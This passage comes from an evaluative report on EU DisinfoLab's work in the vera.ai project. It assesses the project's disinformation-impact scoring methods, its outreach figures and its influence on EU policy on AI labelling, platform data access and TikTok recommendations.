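This matters most for legitimate activism. The organisers of a climate march might set up new accounts that post about nothing else. The accounts might share a logo and publish the same text at the same hour on several platforms, while celebrities and newspapers spread the message. The march would then meet about eight indicators. Another five, such as a sudden spike in messages and an unusual number of reshares, would bring it to 26%, in the same band as QAnon and Operation Overload.

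EU DisinfoLab could have tested the score on an innocent case from its own 2021 work. *The Impact Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) describes how the Philippine news site Rappler and the analysis firm Graphika studied tweets about President Rodrigo Duterte in 2020. Graphika concluded that the criticism of Duterte was organic. It came from many communities, most of them interested in entertainment and culture, and many accounts had used the hashtag #OustDuterte only once. A low score for this case would have been some evidence that the method can tell protest from manipulation.

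Research in the project gives further reason for caution. A study of 19 Facebook communities by the universities of Amsterdam and Urbino found that media groups, political supporters and an influence operation could leave similar patterns of coordination (summarised in Rogers, Koronska and colleagues, 2025, *Disinformation Impact and Platform Algorithm Assessments*). Giglietto and colleagues report warnings from the 2024 conference that detection tools could harm marginalised groups most and give more power to platforms, police and governments.

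Romero Vicente intends the score to improve understanding of CIB tactics and give investigators a practical tool, which are more modest aims than the word "probability" suggests. In the slides, Romero Vicente writes that investigators must evaluate the combination of indicators carefully, and invites suggestions for improving the score. The method is useful as a structured way to describe a known campaign and compare it with others, because investigators have to show which signs they found and others can then dispute a particular entry. The percentage adds little to that list of signs, and readers can easily mistake it for a measured likelihood.

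In another project, EU DisinfoLab has since used levels of certainty instead of percentages. Its *Checklist for incident qualification* (2026), which helps investigators identify foreign interference, ends with a rating of low, medium or high certainty. High certainty requires evidence for every condition. Medium certainty is for cases in which the investigator strongly believes that an incident is foreign interference but can't confirm it. These levels are less precise than a percentage, but the reader can tell from them how good the evidence is.

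### Measuring impact

Rogers and colleagues distinguish between potential and effective impact. Researchers infer potential impact from views, shares and spread, while effective impact means real changes in attitudes or behaviour. Examples of effective impact include people drinking bleach to try to cure COVID-19 and harassing restaurant staff over the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory. The number of people a false story reaches doesn't show how much effective impact it had. To prove that, researchers usually have to study the people exposed and show that the falsehood caused the change. Most methods count views instead because it is far easier.

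In September 2025 EU DisinfoLab compared six frameworks in *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025). A longer version appears in Rogers and colleagues, who also rated how much each framework leaves to speculation:

| Framework | Origin | Main emphasis | Warning system | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | Pamment | Reach and harm | No | Medium |
| DISARM | DISARM Foundation | Reach and harm | No | Medium |
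| CIB detection tree | EU DisinfoLab | Reach | No | Medium |
| Breakout Scale | Ben Nimmo | Reach, with doubts about metrics | Yes | Low |
| Impact-Risk Index | EU DisinfoLab | Reach and engagement | Yes | Low |
| Response-Impact Framework | EU DisinfoLab | Effect of countermeasures | No | High |

EU DisinfoLab published three of the six frameworks, so it was partly assessing its own work. The assessment was not especially lenient, since one of its frameworks received the worst rating for speculation. The detection tree did only moderately well. Rogers and colleagues, who include two EU DisinfoLab researchers, concluded that it sets out what investigators should measure but lacks a clear method for interpreting the results. They wrote this eight months after EU DisinfoLab published the fifty-indicator score.

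Only two frameworks have thresholds for identifying cases that need urgent attention. One is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed for whole influence operations. It is based on the idea that a message must reach a community before it can change that community's beliefs, and that researchers can track the message as it moves from one community to the next. The highest of its six categories is for operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

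EU DisinfoLab's Impact-Risk Index assesses single hoaxes. Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) updated it to cover AI and suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It has eight indicators, including engagement, views, languages and calls to action. The calculator converts each to a value between 0 and 1 and averages them. A result above 0.5 means high risk, and one above 0.75 is "alarming".

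This is clearer than the tree, but equal weights again produce odd results. Coverage by one mainstream outlet adds 0.125, as much as more than a million views. A hoax with no views or shares can score 0.375, a "moderate" risk, if AI-run accounts coordinate to post it on TikTok with AI translations and a photorealistic AI image. That may be reasonable because the index is meant to give early warning of what could happen, but it would be wrong to read the score as a measure of what the hoax did.

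Of the six frameworks, only EU DisinfoLab's Response-Impact Framework assesses the effect of countermeasures, such as removing accounts or exposing an operation. Its criteria are a fall in the campaign's reach and gains such as greater public awareness. DISARM lists possible responses but doesn't explain how to assess them. The Response-Impact Framework also lacks specific guidance on measurement, so a government or platform can't use any of the six to find out reliably whether its response worked.

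### The target the consortium replaced

The consortium originally set a KPI that its impact assessments should have a Pearson correlation above 0.6 with expert ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no such relationship. To check whether they met the KPI, the partners would have had to score a set of campaigns and compare their scores with experts' ratings of the same campaigns.

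Rogers and colleagues explain that the partners changed the target because experts do not agree on what impact is. This is a problem because, if one expert rates reach and another rates harm, a weak correlation may be due more to differences between the experts than to the method. But the partners could have chosen one definition, asked several experts to apply it, and checked how far they agreed before testing the method against their ratings.

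The partners developed a method with experts at a summer school in Amsterdam in 2024. The group counted each account's connections in a network of coordinated sharing and used the patterns to distinguish types of network, such as media groups, grassroots supporters and influence operations. Rogers and colleagues describe the typology as validated and treat the degree of coordination as a measure of impact.

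The new target is much easier to meet, because a correlation can turn out to be as low as 0.3, whereas a workshop with experts will almost always produce something they helped to develop. The related KPI on detecting coordination has a similar weakness. Giglietto and colleagues list EU DisinfoLab's scores of 32% to 64% under "agreement" with expert ratings, but they report no separate expert ratings of the three campaigns to compare those scores with.

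EU DisinfoLab's own cases also show that coordination is a poor indicator of impact. "Save the Children" had a large impact with few signs of coordination. Operation Overload was highly coordinated, but ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* found that it had little influence in the second quarter of 2025, even as it expanded.

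## What did the outreach and policy work consist of, and what came of it?

EU DisinfoLab connected vera.ai with similar EU projects, promoted its results through events and a newsletter, and published research on how platforms handle AI-generated content. The consortium beat most of its outreach targets by a wide margin, but the targets count activity such as talks and papers, so it's hard to tell from them how many people used the results. EU rules now cover several of the things the partners asked for. In most cases the EU was already moving in that direction, so the partners' influence is difficult to show.

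### The cluster of AI projects

While vera.ai was running, the European Commission also funded other projects on AI and disinformation. EU DisinfoLab built a web page for vera.ai, *'AI Against Disinformation' cluster*, that presents vera.ai and five of these projects as a group. AI4Trust was developing a platform that monitors social media and news for fact-checkers, and TITAN was developing a chatbot that coaches citizens in checking claims. AI4Media ran a research network, while AI-CODE worked on generative AI services for media professionals. AI4Debunk planned its own browser plugin, but for ordinary citizens. Because their work overlapped so much, the projects had good reason to keep each other informed.

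The cluster's main events were two conferences in Brussels called "Meet the Future of AI". About 90 people attended the first, on 29 June 2023, including people from four projects and the Commission. The second, on 19 June 2024, dealt with generative AI and democracy and had about 60 participants. These were small meetings for specialists, but they reached officials. Krisztina Stump, who headed the Commission unit for media convergence and social media, spoke at the second.

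Spangenberg and Gentil credit vera.ai as a whole with coordinating the cluster in 2024 and with a leading role in both conferences. The web page is the only part of the cluster's work that they credit to EU DisinfoLab by name. They also write that this cooperation made the field less fragmented, but they don't measure the effect. The cluster has continued after vera.ai ended. Its page on the website of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, is titled *AI Against Disinformation Cluster* and now lists a seventh project, ELLIOT.

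### Talks, training and the newsletter

EU DisinfoLab gave vera.ai a booth at its 2023 and 2024 annual conferences, where visitors could try the tools. The 2025 conference in Ljubljana, which had more than 600 participants, also included a presentation of the project. EU DisinfoLab also hosted webinars, including one on detecting synthetic media and one by Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, vera.ai's scientific director, on generative AI and disinformation.

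EU DisinfoLab's widest channel was *Disinfo Update*, a newsletter with more than 11,000 subscribers. In the summer of 2024, for example, it used the newsletter to announce an updated review of platforms' rules on AI. The newsletter belongs to EU DisinfoLab and covers the whole field, so vera.ai could reach its readers but did not build that readership.

The consortium's outreach figures run to 14 September 2025:

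| Measure | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at industry and academic events | 70 | 149 |
| Scientific publications | 42 | 89 |
| Training events | 19 | 43 |
| People trained | 1,000 | about 4,290 |
| Presentations to potential customers | 13 | 55 |
| Stars and forks on GitHub (bookmarks and copies of the code) | 100 | 857 |
| Website page views | 67,000 | 78,060 |
| Followers on Twitter, now X | 1,400 | 1,714 |
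| Tweet impressions | 660,000 | 264,900 in the first year, then no data |

Spangenberg and Gentil write that the project met all its KPIs. They can't know this for tweet impressions, because X began charging for the statistics and the consortium decided not to pay. Some targets were also very low, which matters more than the missing data. The partners trained about 800 people in the first year, which was eight times that year's target and most of the target for all three years.

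The number of people trained is also partly an estimate, since the partners often couldn't count large audiences. The University of Amsterdam's summer and winter schools may account for a good share of the total. Spangenberg and Gentil include these schools in their description of workshops and training. Rogers and colleagues put attendance at more than 300 for each of three winter schools and more than 150 for each of three summer schools. Many of the students probably came for the schools' wider programme, of which vera.ai was only a part.

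Public interest looks more modest on YouTube, where the project's channel had 31 videos, most with between 50 and 100 views. The most popular, about the Database of Known Fakes, had 304. Many people may have seen the same material live, since the two closing sessions in June 2025 drew more than 250 participants.

All these figures come from the consortium itself, and they measure what the partners did and who attended. A journalist who attends a training session counts once, whether or not they use the plugin afterwards. GitHub activity and the plugin's user numbers come closer to measuring use. Spangenberg and Gentil don't break the totals down by partner, so EU DisinfoLab's share of the 149 talks is unknown.

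### Labels for AI-generated content

The main policy paper that EU DisinfoLab produced itself was a factsheet on platforms' rules for misinformation made or altered with AI. Raquel Miguel, a senior researcher at EU DisinfoLab, compared the rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (Miguel, 2023). She first published the factsheet in September 2023 and updated it that December and again in June 2024. Noémie Krack, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, reviewed it. The wording of such rules matters legally because the DSA gives users ways to complain when a platform fails to enforce its own terms.

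In September 2023 only Facebook and TikTok mentioned AI directly in their rules against disinformation. Over the following months most of the platforms added rules, and Miguel (2024), a summary for vera.ai, found that they mostly relied on labelling:

- **YouTube** began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content, which works only if creators are honest.
- **TikTok** began to label AI content uploaded from other platforms automatically.
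- **Meta**, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced more labels and fewer removals. From July 2024 it would no longer remove a manipulated video unless the video also broke another rule, such as the ban on voter interference.
- **X** announced no changes in 2024.

Miguel thought Meta's decision could be a step backward, because its other rules might not cover all the harm a fake can do. Miguel believed labels should complement stronger measures such as removal. Miguel also criticised the platforms for ignoring AI-generated text, even though OpenAI had recently reported that influence operations were using its tools to write it. Platforms left most of the work to users and AI companies, so a fake that neither had labelled could easily get through. Miguel wanted platforms to take more of this responsibility, work more closely with experts and keep their rules up to date.

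The factsheet compares written policies, so it can't show how often the platforms applied their labels. The call for platforms to detect more content themselves also has a drawback that Miguel doesn't discuss. On a platform with millions of uploads, even a detector with a low error rate would mislabel many real pictures.

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The duty to disclose also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This partly closes the gap that Miguel found for text.

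But the Act places these duties on AI companies and people who use AI professionally. It exempts people who use AI only for personal purposes, as Wistehube, Lavoir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handbook on the legal and ethical obligations to developers and deployers*, the EBU's legal guide for makers of fact-checking tools. The Act therefore leaves much of the work to the AI industry, which was part of Miguel's objection. Platforms' responsibility comes mainly from the DSA. Its Article 35 lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but it mentions only images, audio and video.

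Wistehube and colleagues wrote that the transparency duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators later reached a political agreement, in early May 2026, on a set of amendments to the Act called the AI Omnibus, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026). Developers who use the handbook should therefore check its dates against the amended law.

Miguel's 2024 update came out after EU lawmakers had approved the text of the AI Act, so it can't have influenced the original labelling duties. A stronger link between vera.ai and the rules is the voluntary code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which is meant to help companies comply with Article 50. EU DisinfoLab announced that Bontcheva had become chair of the code's Working Group 1, which deals with how AI providers mark their output and make it detectable.

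The appointment gave a leading member of the consortium a direct role in drafting EU guidance on a subject that vera.ai had studied for three years. It is good evidence of access and recognised expertise. Showing that the project also influenced the code's content would require tracing particular passages back to its research, which is difficult because a chair has to reconcile the views of many participants. The credit for the appointment belongs to Bontcheva and Sheffield, since EU DisinfoLab only reported it.

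The white paper *Generative AI and Disinformation* also covered Bontcheva's field. Members of vera.ai, TITAN, AI4Media and AI4Trust wrote it, with vera.ai in the lead. EU DisinfoLab describes it as a review of past and present developments that also raises issues for the future, so it was more a survey of the research than a set of demands to lawmakers.

### Election risks

In early 2024 the Commission was preparing guidelines on how very large platforms should reduce risks to elections. People from several vera.ai partners responded to its consultation, and the project later published some of their comments. They wrote as individuals, so the comments did not represent the position of the whole consortium or of EU DisinfoLab.

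The consultation ran from 8 February to 7 March and received input from 77 contributors, according to the European Commission's summary of the results, *Digital Services Act* (2024). The Commission published the guidelines on 26 March. They recommend that platforms clearly label AI-generated content such as deepfakes, adapt and enforce their terms, and cover AI in media literacy campaigns. They also recommend that platforms review their measures after each election and publish a version of the review.

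EUbusiness reports that the guidelines took account of the consultation, but it refers to all 77 contributors together. The Commission published the guidelines only 19 days after the consultation ended, which left little time for major changes. A passage that the Commission added after the consultation and that closely matched a vera.ai proposal would be better evidence of influence. Without one, the record shows only that the partners took part in the consultation.

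Miguel was also cautious about how much the guidelines had affected platforms. Some new platform policies matched the Commission's recommendations but came out before the guidelines, and others did not mention the guidelines.

The guidelines are not binding, and platforms can leave the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, as X did. The code gained more formal standing, however, when the Commission brought it into the DSA framework on 13 February 2025, according to the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback (2025). Miguel had expected this step, which was already part of the EU's plans.

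### Access to platform data

vera.ai's researchers had practical reasons to want better access to data. Meta closed CrowdTangle while they were using it, and X rejected their application for access. When the project studied TikTok comments on Romania's 2025 presidential run-off, it found that fewer than 3,000 accounts had written nearly half of all the comments it collected. But a quarter of the comments were out of reach, because TikTok's interface slowed down or stopped after a few thousand.

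One of the project's earliest policy papers, *vera.ai Policy Relevant Evidence*, therefore called for better data access tools, simpler applications and more transparency about how researchers use social media data. EU DisinfoLab's project page lists the paper without naming an author, so it is safest to treat it as the consortium's work.

Bontcheva argued in an article for EDMO, *Issues with data access and why they hinder transparency*, that the debate about data access under the DSA focused too much on individual platforms, even though disinformation moves between them. If a false story starts on Telegram and then spreads through TikTok and Facebook, data from any one platform shows only part of its path. Bontcheva also represented vera.ai at a workshop where researchers described their experience with platforms' data interfaces, according to EDMO (2024).

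Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two main routes to platform data. One covers public data, such as posts anyone can see, and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations. The other covers data that platforms keep internally. To get it, researchers need approval from a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and an affiliation with a research organisation, a category that can include some civil society groups.

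The Commission adopted detailed rules for the internal-data route in a delegated act in July 2025. The national coordinator decides which technical, legal and organisational arrangements a platform must use to share the data, as Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* explains. The act also covers data formats and documentation. On 2 October 2025, EU DisinfoLab hosted a webinar to explain the new rules, where Vinagre (2025) presented *Navigating the DSA Delegated Act on Data Access*.

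This gives researchers a more standard procedure, close to what was requested in the vera.ai paper. But many other researchers wanted the same thing, and the right to access was already in the DSA, which the EU adopted in 2022. The project can fairly claim to have supported the change, but there is no good evidence that its work caused it.

Researchers are still waiting for much of the benefit. In 2026 the Commission and several national coordinators met platforms to help with the first requests from vetted researchers (Digital Watch, *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*). The scope of the law is also open to dispute, and Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for a broad reading of the access provisions in *Seeing in the dark* (2026). Bontcheva's objection still holds, because each platform has its own duty to supply data and researchers have to combine the data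 themselves.

The public-data route has worked poorly in at least one large test. In December 2024 a research team asked platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language, according to PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals*. Only LinkedIn supplied them. Meta and YouTube did not respond. TikTok granted access to its data interface more than three months later, too late for that round of the study. Such delays are especially damaging during elections, because the campaign may end before the data arrive.

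### TikTok's recommendations

The project's most detailed legal proposals are in D4.3, the deliverable by Rogers and colleagues that also compares the impact frameworks. The proposals concern algorithmic amplification, in which a platform's recommendation system makes some content much more visible than the rest. The universities of Amsterdam and Urbino, KInIT and EU DisinfoLab produced the deliverable together. Its revision history suggests that EU DisinfoLab's staff worked on the TikTok review with Amsterdam, but doesn't show who wrote the recommendations.

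Rogers and colleagues reviewed six recent studies of TikTok and concluded that its "For You" feed quickly narrows to a user's apparent interests. In one study, this happened within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half. The feed seemed to depend more on how long people watch a video than on whether they like it or follow its creator. Users therefore have little deliberate control over what they see, and people who want to spread false stories can try to exploit the system.

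The evidence about likes is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Much of it comes from experiments with automated accounts. In a KInIT study for vera.ai, researchers compared the feed of an account that behaved neutrally with that of an account that watched, liked or followed in a particular way. When they later asked TikTok for the accounts' data, many of the likes and follows were missing. Those likes may have had no effect on the feeds because TikTok never registered them. The team also had trouble reproducing earlier studies, since TikTok kept changing and the original code was often incomplete.

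Rogers and colleagues also read TikTok's official risk assessments for 2023 and 2024. They found long reports with redactions, few numbers and no charts. TikTok mostly discussed which kinds of content could cause harm, with little about how its recommendation system might spread them. The four recommendations build on duties that TikTok already has under the DSA:

| DSA articles | Existing duty | What Rogers and colleagues want |
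|---|---|---|
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the platform's design | Explicit assessment of how attackers could exploit recommendations |
| 38 | Offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user | Disclosure of the main factors behind recommendations, and real user control |
| 40 | Give vetted researchers access to data | Access to recommendation systems and internal data, so that researchers can audit them |
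| 42 | Publish reports on risks and audits | Machine-readable reports with data and methods that others can reproduce |

The request for data access is the best supported of these, because outside experiments can't settle even basic questions such as whether likes matter. Most of the other requests are for stricter application of existing law, which regulators could pursue without new legislation.

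The timing again makes influence hard to show. The Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok in December 2024, after suspected interference in Romania's presidential election. The consortium submitted D4.3 nine months later, after the Commission had also adopted its rules on access to internal data. The work of Rogers and colleagues could still influence how regulators enforce the law, but it can't have prompted either decision.

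### Use by EU bodies

The clearest case of an EU institution using EU DisinfoLab's work is a toolkit for investigators that the EEAS published in 2024. It explains how to use open sources to detect foreign information manipulation that targets people's identity. EU DisinfoLab prepared the toolkit and presented it at a launch in Brussels and in a webinar that December. Its publication is much stronger evidence that the EEAS used EU DisinfoLab's work than a similar opinion in a policy paper, which could show only that the two agreed. The toolkit offers practical advice and has no legal force. EU DisinfoLab lists the webinar among its vera.ai highlights but doesn't present the toolkit as a product of the project.

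EDMO is also adding vera.ai's tools to its version of Truly Media, which makes them available to its network of fact-checkers. This is direct evidence of adoption, but other partners developed the tools. CORDIS lists platform governance and DSA compliance only as areas where the project's results could be useful. Papadopoulos, the coordinator, expects the strongest impact in journalism and fact-checking.
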